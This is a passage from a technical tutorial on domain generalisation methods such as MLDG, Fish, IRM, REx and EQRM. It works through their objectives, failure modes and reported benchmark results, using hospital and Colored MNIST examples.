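MetaReg uses simulated shifts to learn a penalty on the parameters instead of the parameters themselves. Balaji and colleagues split the network into a shared feature extractor and a small task network for each environment. They repeatedly pick two environments, $a$ and $b$, copy the task network for $a$, and train the copy on $a$ for a few steps with the penalty

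$$\sum_i \varphi_i\,|\theta_i|$$

added to the loss. They then adjust the coefficients $\varphi_i$ so that the result has a lower loss on $b$. A positive coefficient shrinks its parameter towards zero and a negative one makes it larger. At the end they fix the coefficients and train a fresh task network on all the environments with the learned penalty.

On PACS, MetaReg raised average accuracy from 69.28% to 72.62% with AlexNet, from 79.9% to 81.7% with ResNet-18 and from 82.6% to 83.6% with ResNet-50, so the gain was smaller with stronger networks. Learning the penalty's coefficients seems to matter. On art paintings with ResNet-18, the learned penalty scored 83.7%, compared with 79.9% for the baseline and 79.7% for the same kind of penalty with equal coefficients.

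Dou and colleagues' method, MASF, keeps the virtual step but replaces the label loss in the virtual test with two losses on the features. They argue that the label loss is too far removed from the features to guide them well. One of the new losses compares how the model confuses classes in different environments. If the model rates cartoon dogs as more similar to horses than to houses, it should do the same for photographs. The other loss pulls examples of the same class together and pushes different classes apart, whatever their environment.

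These losses also work without simulated shifts, so Dou and colleagues could test the parts separately. On PACS, pooled training scored 71.70%, simulated shifts alone 72.52%, the feature losses alone 73.88%, and everything together 75.21%. The feature losses contributed more than the simulation, which added 1.3 points on top of them. In outlining three types of tissue on brain scans from four clinical centres, MASF beat pooled training at every held-out centre, but only by 0.2 to 1.3 points on a 100-point overlap score.

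### Matching gradients without second derivatives

The gradient of the MLDG objective is

$$F'(\theta) + \beta\,\big(I - \alpha F''(\theta)\big)\,G'(\theta'),$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $F''$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes the curvature of the loss. Shi, Seely and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization*, reward agreement between the gradients of every pair of environments and avoid second derivatives altogether. Their algorithm, Fish, copies the parameters, takes one ordinary gradient step with the copy on each environment in random order, and then moves the original part of the way towards the copy.

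To see why this rewards agreement, take two environments with gradients $g_1, g_2$ and Hessians $H_1, H_2$. After a step on the first, the gradient on the second is roughly $g_2 - \alpha H_2 g_1$. The copy has then moved by $-\alpha(g_1 + g_2) + \alpha^2 H_2 g_1$. Averaged over the two possible orders, the last term is

$$\tfrac{\alpha^2}{2}\,(H_2 g_1 + H_1 g_2) = \tfrac{\alpha^2}{2}\,\nabla(g_1\cdot g_2),$$

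which is a small step towards a larger dot product. In the one-parameter example with optima at 1 and 3, starting from 2.5 with $\alpha = 0.1$, a plain step on the summed loss leads to 2.400. Fish's copy ends at 2.415 or 2.395 depending on the order, with an average of 2.405. *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches* (2023) accordingly describes MLDG as conceptually similar to Fish.

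Shi and colleagues tested Fish on simple shapes. Within each training environment, colour reveals the shape, but the colours differ between environments. In the test set, the colours no longer match the shapes. Fish passed 90% accuracy once there were ten training environments. ERM also learned to ignore colour but needed more environments. Its accuracy stayed near 50%, which is chance, until there were 20, and reached 95% only with 40 or more.

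Fish's results on real data are less clear. On tumour slides from a new hospital, Fish scored 74.7% and Shi and colleagues' own ERM runs scored 70.5%, but the ERM runs varied by 12 points. On CivilComments, where the task is to classify online comments and the demographic groups are the same in training and testing, Fish raised worst-group accuracy from 58.1% to 72.8%. Fish did worse than ERM on animal photographs from 324 camera locations and no better on reviews by 7,676 people. Shi and colleagues attribute the last two results to the large number of environments, which they think also hurts other domain generalisation methods.

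### Using unlabelled data at test time

*Adaptive Risk Minimization* (Zhang, Marklund and colleagues, 2020) restores the adaptation that MLDG drops. It assumes that the model will receive a batch of unlabelled inputs from the new environment before it has to predict. In training, each batch comes from a single environment. The model first adapts to the inputs without using the labels, and the update then uses the labels to lower the adapted model's loss on the same batch.

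The simplest version uses batch normalisation, a layer found in many networks that rescales features by their mean and spread. This version computes both from the current environment's batch during training and testing. On handwriting from 35 new people, the lowest accuracy for any writer was 62.9% with ERM. Recomputing the statistics only at test time raised this to 66.9%, and also training the network that way raised it to 72.6%. Some marks could be a "2" or an "a" depending on the writer, so no fixed classifier can read them correctly for everyone.

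Unlike MLDG, the method needs a batch of inputs from the new environment to adapt to, and a model that must diagnose its first patient at a new hospital has none. Updating after each input helps, and on rotated digits it brought accuracy close to its full level within 10 images. The inputs must also contain information about how labels relate to them in the new environment, which the dense, pale patches at the fourth hospital lacked.

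### Matching curvature as well

Two environments can have the same optimal parameters even though their losses rise at different rates away from the optimum. For example, the losses $F = \tfrac12(\theta-2)^2$ and $G = 2(\theta-2)^2$ are both lowest at $\theta = 2$, where both gradients are zero, but at $\theta = 2.5$ the first loss is 0.125 and the second is 0.5. Matching the Hessians, here 1 and 4, would remove this difference.

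Chen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Moment Alignment*, turn this into a bound. They assume that one classifier is optimal in every training environment and that its loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least some fixed amount in every direction. For any classifier whose squared distance from the optimum is at most $\delta$, the extra loss in the new environment exceeds the extra loss in training by at most about

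$$\frac{\delta}{2}\,\max_{e\neq e'}\,\lVert H_e - H_{e'}\rVert_F.$$

In the example this is $\tfrac12 \times 0.25 \times 3 = 0.375$, exactly the difference between 0.5 and 0.125. If no classifier is optimal everywhere, differences between the gradients matter too.

The same theory connects gradient methods to feature alignment. For a linear last layer with squared loss, the Hessian is the average of $\phi(x)\phi(x)^\top$, which contains the same information as the means and covariances of the features. Chen and colleagues therefore classify CORAL as a form of Hessian matching, along with Fishr, which matches the variance of the gradients of individual examples. Their algorithm, CMA, matches both gradients and Hessians. It uses exact formulas for the last layer, which require less computation than the approximations in earlier methods.

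The bound holds only if the new environment is a mixture of the training environments. Chen and colleagues defend this assumption on the grounds that a mixture of enough bell curves can approximate any smooth distribution. But that result requires freely chosen components, and a developer with data from three hospitals has only three fixed ones. If a new hospital's distribution isn't a mixture of those three, the bound gives no guarantee.

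### Do the training environments differ in the right way?

MLDG assumes that the gaps among the training environments resemble the gap to the new one. This assumption fits the Cart-Pole experiment well because three of the nine pole lengths are held out at random, and on average about two of those three lie between lengths the model has trained on, while the rest lie just outside the training range. The assumption fits badly when a new hospital uses a stain that is missing from the training data, since no virtual test contains that stain.

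When the training environments are very similar, the virtual test is no harder than ordinary training. In the extreme case, $F$ and $G$ are the same function, and the parameters that minimise it also minimise the MLDG objective, so MLDG has the same solution as ERM. Shi and colleagues examined a similar case by giving Fish randomly mixed groups instead of the real environments. Accuracy fell to that of ERM on two datasets, from 100% to 50% on the coloured shapes with ten environments and from 68.6% to 66.5% on OfficeHome. On VLCS, real and random groups gave 77.6% and 77.7%, which suggests that Fish made no use of the differences between the real environments.

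Having few environments is a separate problem. With two hospitals, there is only one pair to compare, and each virtual training part contains a single hospital. Three hospitals give three pairs, which is still a small sample of how hospitals can differ. One response is to create the virtual test data artificially. *Meta Curvature-Aware Minimization for Domain Generalization* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2024) does this by mixing the visual styles of training images, which avoids holding out a whole environment. This adds styles that fall between the existing ones, but it doesn't produce a stain outside their range.

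### Agreement on the wrong feature

Gradients can also agree because the training environments share the same spurious feature. In the earlier example of two hospitals, 90% and 80% of marked patients are sick, and the same shares of unmarked patients are healthy. A logistic model with one weight, on the marker, starting at zero, has gradients of $-0.4$ and $-0.3$ at these hospitals. The dot product is positive, and a larger weight lowers the loss at both. At the new hospital, where only 10% of marked patients are sick, the gradient is $+0.4$. A virtual step at either training hospital therefore lowers the loss at the other, which MLDG rewards, but raises the loss at the new hospital.

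If the share at the second hospital were 20% instead of 80%, its gradient would be $+0.3$ and the dot product would be negative, which would be evidence against the marker. Gradient agreement therefore helps filter out features whose effect changes direction among the training environments, but it does little to exclude a feature that helps in all of them. On Colored MNIST, a set of digit images in which colour is a spurious feature whose relation to the label can reverse, Fish averaged 51.6% and ERM 52.0%.

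A larger dot product doesn't necessarily mean the gradients agree more either, because it also grows with their length. In the one-parameter example, the expanded objective equals $(1-\alpha)(\theta-2)^2 + 1 + \alpha$. For $\alpha$ above 1 it has no minimum, and training would drive the parameter to infinity, where both gradients are large and point the same way. When Shi and colleagues optimised the dot product directly, they divided it by the gradients' lengths to keep the gradients from exploding.

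### Choosing the split and the step, and what they cost

At each step, Li and colleagues held out two of six environments in their control tasks, and Dou and colleagues held out one of three. Drawing a new random split each time prevents the bias that a fixed split introduces, as with the 1.994 above. Related environments should stay on the same side of the split. If two hospitals share a laboratory and only one is held out, the laboratory's stain also appears in the virtual training set, which makes the virtual test too easy.

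The split also affects how much weight each environment gets. With three hospitals, one held out and $\beta = 1$, the held-out hospital has twice the weight of each of the others in that step, because $F$ averages the losses of the other two. Random splits even out the weights over time, and setting $\beta = \tfrac12$ makes them equal within each step.

The virtual step is usually tiny. Li and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.0005 on PACS, and Dou and colleagues used 0.00001. With $\alpha = 0.0005$ and two gradients of length 2 pointing the same way, the reward is only 0.002. A developer can measure the effect by recording the virtual test loss just before and just after the virtual step:

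- If the two values are practically equal, the run is close to ERM, and a larger $\alpha$ is worth trying.
- If the loss usually rises, what the model learns in one part of the split hurts in the other, and it is worth checking for differences in labelling rules or spurious features.
- If the loss on the virtual training part rises as well, the step is too large and has overshot.

It also helps to compare the virtual training and test losses before the step. If neither is consistently higher for any choice of held-out environment, the splits simulate little or no shift.

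MLDG adds no parameters, but each update needs gradients at two sets of parameters and a Hessian-vector product. Software can compute this product without building the Hessian, which would have about 600 trillion entries for a network with 25 million parameters. Balaji and colleagues considered MLDG hard to scale to deep networks such as ResNet and restricted their own meta-learning to the last layers. Dou and colleagues found that second derivatives added little to the training time, and they trained a ResNet-50.

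Dropping the Hessian term from the update reduces computation further. With $\beta = 1$, this keeps half of the reward for agreement when averaged over both versions of a split, because the gradient $G'(\theta')$ is still evaluated after the virtual step. Fish works on the same principle, and on the coloured shapes it ran about ten times faster than optimising the dot product directly.

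## Training for one predictor or one level of loss everywhere

In the earlier example of two hospitals, 90% of marked patients are sick at one and 80% at the other. MLDG rewards a model for using the marker, because giving it more weight lowers the loss at both. But the marker's relationship with disease differs between the hospitals, which is a reason not to rely on the marker. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proposes a method, IRM, that uses such differences to decide which features to keep.

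### One classifier that is optimal in every environment

IRM looks for features on which a single classifier is the best possible one in every training environment:

$$\min_{w,\,\phi}\; \sum_{e=1}^{m} R_e(w\circ\phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{w'} R_e(w'\circ\phi)\;\text{ for every } e.$$

The constraint rules out the marker. At the first hospital, the best classifier would give a marked patient a 90% chance of being sick, and at the second, 80%, so no single classifier is optimal at both. If cell density predicts tumour equally well at every hospital, the features can include density. For squared loss and cross-entropy, the usual loss in classification, the constraint means that the average label for a given feature value must be the same in every environment where that value occurs, though the value may occur more often in some environments than in others.

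Features that are the same for every patient also satisfy the constraint if disease is equally common everywhere. The sum of risks in the objective favours useful features over these.

### The causal argument

Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate the idea with a variable $Y$ that has one cause and one effect. Say that $X_1$ is exposure to a toxin, $Y$ the severity of a disease, and $X_2$ the level of a protein that the disease raises:

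$$X_1 \sim N(0,\sigma^2),\qquad Y = X_1 + N(0,\sigma^2),\qquad X_2 = Y + N(0,1).$$

Suppose $\sigma^2$ is 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other. A regression of $Y$ on both variables gives $X_1$ and $X_2$ weights of 0.09 and 0.91 in the first environment, and 0.05 and 0.95 in the second. A regression on $X_2$ alone gives it a weight of 0.952 in the first and 0.976 in the second. Only the regression on $X_1$ alone gives the same weight in both environments, which is 1, so IRM selects it. ERM and group DRO both put most of the weight on $X_2$, because it is the better predictor in both environments and in any mixture of them.

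$X_1$ is preferable because its relationship with $Y$ stays the same when other parts of the system change. If a faulty machine at a new hospital reports a protein level of one million for everyone, a predictor that uses $X_2$ fails completely, while one that uses only $X_1$ works as before. Arjovsky and colleagues consider all environments in which the average of $Y$ given its direct causes stays the same and the noise in $Y$ stays within limits. Across these environments, a predictor is invariant exactly when it uses only the direct causes, and such a predictor also has the lowest worst-case risk.

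The causal argument applies to images only indirectly, because pixels do not cause a diagnosis. Arjovsky and colleagues reply that the causal relationships hold between the things in the picture, and that looking for stable correlations is a practical way to find those relationships without drawing a causal graph.

### The gradient penalty

IRM's constraint puts one optimisation problem inside another, which is hard to solve for a neural network. The practical version, IRMv1, lets $\phi$ output the prediction itself, multiplies it by a number $w$ fixed at 1, and penalises the model if a different $w$ would lower the loss:

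$$\min_{\phi}\;\sum_{e=1}^{m}\left[R_e(\phi)+\lambda\left(\frac{\partial R_e(w\cdot\phi)}{\partial w}\bigg|_{w=1}\right)^{2}\right].$$

In the marker example, the marker and label are each coded as $+1$ or $-1$, the prediction is $c$ times the marker, and the loss is half the squared error. The derivatives at the two hospitals are then $c(c-0.8)$ and $c(c-0.6)$. ERM gives $c=0.7$, where the derivatives are $-0.07$ and $+0.07$, so scaling the predictions up slightly would reduce the loss at the first hospital, and scaling them down slightly would reduce it at the second.

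The squared derivatives sum to 0.0098, while ignoring the marker raises the total loss from 0.51 to 1.00. IRMv1 therefore drops the marker only if $\lambda$ is above about 50. The penalty needs a larger weight when the training environments are more alike. If the shares of sick patients were 90% and 88%, for example, $\lambda$ would have to be above about 1,250.

The squared derivative estimated from a mini-batch is too large on average, because squaring makes noise of either sign positive. Arjovsky and colleagues avoid this by multiplying the derivatives from two independent mini-batches.

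### What a single number fails to check

IRMv1 checks only whether rescaling all the predictions would help, which is a weaker condition than IRM's. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) gives an example where this matters. In terms of the tumour slides, suppose density matches the label for 90% of patches at every hospital, and the stain matches it for 80% at hospital 1, 75% at hospital 2 and 10% at a new hospital. The table gives half the squared error.

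| Predictor | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 | New hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM (density only) | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1 with very large $\lambda$ | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

The IRMv1 solution relies on the stain even more than ERM does. It is overconfident when density and stain agree and underconfident when they disagree, and at each training hospital these errors cancel exactly in the derivative that IRMv1 penalises. Adding any number of hospitals doesn't change the trained predictor, as long as the stain matches the label for more than 72% of patches at each.

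When Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on a version of this problem with coloured digits, IRMv1 did about as well as ERM rather than worse. The failure was milder here because real training doesn't reach the exact optimum.

### Weights below zero

Risk extrapolation (REx) compares the losses themselves instead of the best classifiers. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* derives it from group DRO, which maximises a weighted average of the group losses over non-negative weights that sum to one. REx lets the weights go down to some negative number $q_{\min}$:

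$$\max_{\substack{\sum_e q_e = 1\\ q_e\ge q_{\min}}}\;\sum_{e=1}^{m} q_e R_e(f) \;=\; (1-m\,q_{\min})\max_e R_e(f) + q_{\min}\sum_{e=1}^{m} R_e(f).$$

With two environments and $q_{\min}=0$, the environment with the higher loss has weight 1 and the other has weight 0, as in group DRO. With $q_{\min}=-0.5$, the weights are 1.5 and $-0.5$, and the objective becomes

$$1.5\,R_{\max}-0.5\,R_{\min} \;=\; R_{\max}+\tfrac12\,(R_{\max}-R_{\min}).$$

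Suppose model A has losses of 0.10 and 0.30 in two training environments, and model B has a loss of 0.32 in both. ERM and group DRO both select A because its average and maximum losses are lower. The REx objective is $0.45-0.05=0.40$ for A and 0.32 for B, so REx selects B, even though B has a higher loss in both environments.

The negative weight puts the combined environment outside the convex hull of the training environments. Weighting the hospital where 80% of marked patients are sick by 1.5 and the one where 90% are sick by $-0.5$ gives a hospital where 75% are sick. A predictor that relies on the marker errs on 25% of patients there, compared with 20% and 10% in the training hospitals. The hospital from the first section where only 10% of marked patients are sick corresponds to weights of 8 and $-7$. Weights beyond 9 and $-8$ would make some probabilities negative, so no real hospital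 corresponds to them.

In practice, a penalty on the variance of the losses works better than the maximum. This version, V-REx, minimises

$$\sum_{e=1}^{m} R_e(f)+\beta\,\mathrm{Var}\big(R_1(f),\dots,R_m(f)\big).$$

With two environments, the version with weights penalises the absolute difference between the losses, while V-REx penalises the squared difference, which makes the gradients smoother. For the two models above, the variances of the losses are 0.01 and 0, so B has the lower V-REx objective if $\beta$ is above 24.

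The gradient of the objective weights the loss gradient from environment $e$ by $1+\frac{2\beta}{m}(R_e-\bar R)$, where $\bar R$ is the average loss. For model A with $\beta=30$, the weights are $-2$ for the easier environment and $4$ for the harder one, so a training step pushes up the loss in the easier environment.

REx can also help with covariate shift, where IRM can't. If only the mix of inputs differs between hospitals, the same rule is already optimal at all of them, so IRM has nothing to correct. REx still moves a model's limited capacity towards hospitals with higher loss. In two simulated robot-control tasks with added spurious features, REx did better than both IRM and ERM.

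### Between the average and the worst case

REx and group DRO prepare for the worst case, even if it is very unlikely. Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, assume instead that training and new environments are random draws from one population. They minimise the loss that a share $\alpha$ of environments will not exceed, the $\alpha$-quantile. With $\alpha=0.5$ this is the median, and with $\alpha=1$ it is the worst case. Suppose a developer knows how three models would do across a large population of hospitals:

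| Model | Losses | Average | 90% quantile | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 at 70% of hospitals, 0.40 at 30% | 0.155 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.20 at 95% of hospitals, 0.60 at 5% | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.35 at every hospital | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

A developer who cares about the average picks A, one who cares about the worst case picks C, and one who uses quantile risk minimisation with $\alpha=0.9$ picks B.

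The developer has only the training losses, so the algorithm, EQRM, fits a smooth distribution to them at each step and minimises its $\alpha$-quantile. If the distribution is a bell curve, the 90% quantile is the mean plus 1.28 standard deviations. For training losses of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, that quantile is 0.33, which is higher than all three, so EQRM extrapolates as REx does. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the standard deviation dominates and EQRM makes the losses equal, as V-REx does with a large $\beta$.

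Eastwood and colleagues prove that the estimated quantile approaches the true one as the numbers of environments and examples grow, whatever the type of shift. They tested the method on wildlife photographs from 243 training cameras and 48 new ones. The table gives the loss on the new cameras.

| Method | Average | 90% quantile | Worst camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1.31 | 2.73 | 5.25 |
| IRM | 1.53 | 2.36 | 7.46 |
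| Group DRO | 1.73 | 3.36 | 5.54 |
| CORAL | 1.27 | 2.66 | 4.98 |
| EQRM, $\alpha=0.5$ | 1.11 | 2.15 | 4.11 |
| EQRM, $\alpha=0.9$ | 0.98 | 1.81 | 4.48 |
| EQRM, $\alpha=0.99$ | 0.99 | 2.00 | 3.55 |

The setting $\alpha=0.9$ has the lowest 90% quantile, as expected, but also the lowest average, which the theory doesn't predict. Eastwood and colleagues suggest that 48 cameras may be too few to represent the population, or that the new cameras are harder than a random sample would be. In a second test, on molecules, EQRM with $\alpha=0.99$ reduced the worst loss from 16.04 to 7.16 while the average barely changed. The quantiles they report for IRM, group DRO and CORAL in this test must be wrong, since they are far too high for the averages beside them, so only the comparison with ERM is usable.

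Three hospitals are too few to estimate a 90% quantile. Eastwood and colleagues acknowledge that with few environments, $\alpha$ still controls how cautious the method is but can no longer be interpreted precisely as a probability.

### How many environments these methods need

Two spurious features can combine into one that looks stable. Suppose tumour patches average 2 on stain darkness and 1 on image brightness at hospital 1. At hospital 2, they average 1 and 2. Healthy patches always average the negatives of the tumour values, and each feature varies independently within a class with variance 1. Each feature's relationship with the label changes between hospitals, but the sum of the two features averages 3 for tumour patches at both. One classifier on the sum is therefore optimal at both hospitals and is right about 98% of the time. At a new hospital where tumour patches average $-2$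 and $-1$, it is wrong about 98% of the time.

A third training hospital where both features average 1 would expose the problem, because the sum averages 2 there and no other combination of the two features works at all three. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, prove the general rule for linear models with normally distributed features. If there are more environments than spurious features, IRM finds the predictor that ignores all the spurious ones. Otherwise, if the environments' averages are linearly independent, the solution uses spurious features and has a lower training risk than the predictor that ignores them. By this rule, three hospitals are enough to exclude two spurious features, but medical images probably contain many more.

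Other guarantees for linear models are similar. Arjovsky and colleagues' guarantee for IRM requires at least $d-r+d/r$ sufficiently different environments, where $d$ is the number of inputs and $r$ the number of independent features the model keeps. For $d=100$ and $r=50$, that is 52 environments. The guarantee for REx requires environments that set each input to three different values.

Kamath and colleagues give a more optimistic result for IRM with unrestricted classifiers and exact probabilities. If inputs and labels take finitely many values and the probabilities depend on the environment through a sufficiently regular (analytic) formula, almost any two environments are enough to identify everything that is invariant in the whole family. In one of their examples, when the probabilities were off by at most half a percentage point, the only solution for the version with a single-number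 classifier was to predict zero for everything. A moderate $\lambda$ tolerates such errors better than an exact constraint does.

### Non-linear models can satisfy the penalty and still fail

For non-linear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that passes IRM's test in training but fails afterwards. They draw a ball around each training environment's average spurious features, large enough to contain nearly all of its examples. The predictor uses only the invariant features inside the balls and does what ERM would do outside them. With 100 spurious features and a radius about 1.4 times the typical distance of an example from its average, fewer than 4 in a million training examples fall outside the balls. The penalty is then close to zero, and a developer would need an enormous dataset to notice the problem.

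At a new hospital far enough from the training ones, almost every patch falls outside the balls, so the predictor behaves like one trained with ERM. If the spurious features are also strongly reversed there, it can be wrong more than 97% of the time. REx fails under the same construction. Training environments that covered the whole space of possible hospitals would prevent these failures, but Rosenfeld and colleagues point out that ERM or group DRO would then do just as well.

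The proof shows that such a predictor exists and scores well, but not that training would find it. A network that ignores the stain near the training data may well ignore it further away too, since switching at the edge of a ball is a complicated rule to learn. But that would be due to how networks learn, and the objective doesn't guarantee it. Arjovsky and colleagues had been unable to prove a guarantee for non-linear models.

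### When noise differs between environments

Equal losses are the wrong goal if some environments are inherently harder to predict. In the toxin example, suppose exposure has variance 1 at both hospitals, but the noise in severity has variance 1 at one and 4 at the other. The right predictor, $X_1$, has a squared error of 1 at the first hospital and 4 at the second. The protein level $X_2$ has an error of 1 at both, because it differs from $Y$ only by its own measurement noise. A strong variance penalty therefore selects the effect, $X_2$, instead of the cause, $X_1$. If only the measurement noise in $X_2$ varies, REx correctly selects $X_1$.

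*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* reports this weakness in its own experiments. When the noise in the target varied, the squared error in the weights on the effects was 19.2 for REx and 0.10 for IRM in one version of the task. Subtracting the variance of $Y$ from each environment's loss did not fix this and worsened results in cases that had worked before. The paper argues that assuming a fixed mechanism for $Y$, including its noise, is not too restrictive. EQRM's causal guarantee needs the same assumption. It is doubtful for hospitals, since one may have blurrier scanners or less careful labelling than another.

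IRM allows noise levels to differ between environments because it compares only the average label for given features. It can therefore also choose a predictor whose loss varies between environments. Kamath and colleagues describe two predictors that both satisfy IRM's constraint, one with a loss of 0.47 everywhere and one whose loss ranges from about 0.455 to 0.50. If the second predictor's loss is in the lower part of that range in every training environment, IRM picks it, whereas a penalty on the variance of the loss could favour the first.

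### How this differs from class-conditional alignment

Class-conditional alignment keeps $P(\phi(X)\mid Y)$ the same across environments, and IRM keeps the average of $Y$ given $\phi(X)$ the same. If every hospital has the same share of sick patients, features that satisfy the first condition also satisfy the second. If the shares differ, a feature can satisfy one condition but not the other, as two examples from earlier sections show.

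The shadow on the X-rays is equally common among pneumonia patients at every hospital, and equally rare among patients without pneumonia, so class-conditional alignment does not penalise it. IRM does, because a patient with the shadow is much more likely to have pneumonia at a hospital where the disease is common than at one where it is rare. Dense cells indicate the same risk of tumour at both hospitals, so IRM does not penalise them, but a larger share of tumour patches is dense at one hospital than at the other, so class-conditional alignment does.

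IRM therefore suits cases where hospitals see different mixes of patients but the same findings imply the same risk, while class-conditional alignment suits cases where the disease looks the same everywhere but is more common in some places. A developer who expects the second kind of shift but wants to use IRM can reweight the training data so that every hospital has the same share of each label. A given finding then implies the same risk at all of them, but the developer still has to correct the predictions for the share of sick patients at the new hospital.

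### Timing and signs of failure

Results depend heavily on when the penalty starts. If it is strong from the beginning, the network can satisfy it most easily by predicting the same thing for every example, and never learns useful features. If it starts too late, the network has already fitted every training example, so the losses and gradients are close to zero whatever features it uses. In experiments with coloured digits, the best time to raise the penalty was when the gap between training and validation accuracy began to grow. Eastwood and colleagues also found that IRM, V-REx and EQRM needed a period of ordinary training first.

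As with feature alignment, a model that has collapsed to a constant stays at the loss it would get by guessing, about 0.69 for two equally common classes. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) reports this loss for IRMv1 on three classification tasks, in both training and testing. With a different optimisation method, the same objective reached a test loss of 0.51 on one of these tasks, compared with 1.16 for ERM, so the optimiser may cause a collapse, rather than the features.

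With V-REx, the developer should plot each environment's loss separately. If the losses become equal only because the low ones rise, and the highest one doesn't improve on held-out data, the hardest environment may just be noisier. In that case, the penalty makes the model worse at the other hospitals without improving it at the hardest one.

A small IRM penalty is weak evidence that the shared classifier is optimal at every training hospital, because errors can cancel in the penalty. A better check is to freeze the features and fit a new classifier to each hospital. If these classifiers clearly beat the shared one on held-out patients from their own hospitals, the shared classifier isn't optimal everywhere and the features still contain something specific to each hospital. The new classifiers should be able to do more than rescale the shared classifier's output, or the check will miss the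 same errors as IRMv1.

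## One small dataset worked through with each method

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They gave the digits 0 to 4 one label and 5 to 9 the other, then flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so a digit's shape agrees with its label 75% of the time. They then coloured each image red or green so that colour agrees with the final label for 90% of images in one training environment, 80% in the other and 10% in the new one.

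To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the two labels are equally common and the two training environments are the same size. Since colour depends only on the final label, shape and colour are independent given the label. Among images with a misleading colour, for example, 75% still have the right shape.

Suppose the model can follow only colour or only shape. Following colour gives the wrong label for 10% of images in one training environment, 20% in the other and 90% in the new environment. Following shape gives the wrong label for 25% of images in every environment.

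### Objectives that choose colour

ERM selects colour because its average training error is 15%, compared with 25% for shape. Group DRO with the environments as groups also selects colour, because its worst error is 20%, compared with 25% for shape. Giving one environment more weight can't change this, because colour's weighted average error stays between 10% and 20% for any non-negative weights, below shape's 25%.

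MLDG holds out one environment at a time. A model trained on the first environment relies on colour, which also does better in the virtual test on the second, with an error of 20% against 25% for the alternative. With the environments swapped, the errors are 10% and 25%. A virtual test counts against colour only if colour agrees with fewer than 75% of the labels in the held-out environment.

Suppose the developer finds a third training environment where the agreement is 60%. Colour's errors are then 10%, 20% and 40%, which average 23.3%, so ERM still chooses colour. The average over the three virtual tests is also 23.3%. Group DRO switches to shape, because colour's worst error is 40% and shape's is 25%.

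With the original two environments, aligning the overall feature distributions doesn't help either. Half of the images in each environment are green, so a feature that records only colour has zero discrepancy. A feature that records only shape does too, but colour gives a lower prediction loss. The penalty affects a network that keeps both features, because shape and colour match in 70% of images in the first environment and 65% in the second. The network can remove this difference by dropping shape, without losing training accuracy.

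### Objectives that choose shape

Class-conditional alignment compares the environments within each class. Colour agrees with the label for 90% of a class in one environment and 80% in the other, a difference of 0.1. For shape, the difference is zero. If the penalty is $\lambda$ times this difference, the objective is $0.15 + 0.1\lambda$ for colour and 0.25 for shape, so shape has the lower objective when $\lambda$ exceeds 1.

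Arjovsky and colleagues accept that class-conditional alignment could solve this task as well as IRM does, but warn that it would fail if the mix of digits differed between environments. Suppose the digits 5 to 9 make up 50% of images in the first environment and 80% in the second. Shape still matches the label in 75% of images in both. But the share of images that show a 5 to 9 rises from 75% to 92% among those labelled 5 to 9, and from 25% to 57% among those with the other label. Class-conditional alignment therefore penalises shape more than colour.

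IRM rejects colour for the same reason it rejected the marker. The best prediction from colour has 90% confidence in one environment and 80% in the other. The best prediction from shape alone has 75% confidence in both, even when the mix of digits changes, so IRM keeps shape.

V-REx penalises the variance of the losses. For colour, the errors are each 0.05 from their mean, so the variance is $0.05^2 = 0.0025$. The mean loss plus $\lambda$ times the variance is therefore

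$$0.15 + 0.0025\,\lambda \quad\text{for colour}, \qquad 0.25 \quad\text{for shape},$$

and shape is better once $\lambda$ exceeds 40. The threshold depends on conventions. Adding up the losses instead of averaging them, as in the formula in the previous section, doubles it to 80. Dividing by $m-1$ instead of $m$ in the variance halves it. With the third environment from above, it would fall from 40 to about 1.1, because colour's errors would differ much more.

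The version of REx with negative weights also chooses shape if the negative weight can go below $-0.5$. As with the marker, weights of 1.5 and $-0.5$ correspond to an environment with 75% agreement, where both rules misclassify 25% of images. In quantile risk minimisation, a bell curve fitted to colour's two error rates has a 90% quantile of 24%, just below shape's 25%, so the method chooses shape only if $\alpha$ is above about 0.92.

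### Drawing the groups differently

Group DRO can also choose shape, with no change to its objective, if the developer defines the groups by both label and colour, as Sagawa and colleagues did with label and background on Waterbirds. This gives four groups. "Follow colour" is always right in the two groups where colour agrees with the label and always wrong in the other two, so its worst-group error is 100%. "Follow shape" is wrong on 25% of images in every group.

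The new environment lies outside the convex hull of the two training environments but inside the convex hull of these four groups. It is a mixture of them, with 5% of its images in each of the two groups where colour agrees with the label and 45% in each of the other two.

| Method | What it compares | Follow colour | Follow shape | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | Average error | 15% | 25% | Colour |
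| Group DRO, environments as groups | Worst error | 20% | 25% | Colour |
| MLDG | Errors in the two virtual tests | 10%, 20% | 25%, 25% | Colour |
| Marginal alignment | Average error $+\ \lambda\,\times$ overall difference | 0.15 | 0.25 | Colour |
| Class-conditional alignment | Average error $+\ \lambda\,\times$ difference within classes | $0.15 + 0.1\lambda$ | 0.25 | Shape if $\lambda > 1$ |
| IRM | Best confidence in each environment | 90%, 80% | 75%, 75% | Shape |
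| V-REx | Average error $+\ \lambda\,\times$ variance | $0.15 + 0.0025\lambda$ | 0.25 | Shape if $\lambda > 40$ |
| Group DRO, label-and-colour groups | Worst error | 100% | 25% | Shape |
| (Result in the new environment) | Error | 90% | 25% | |

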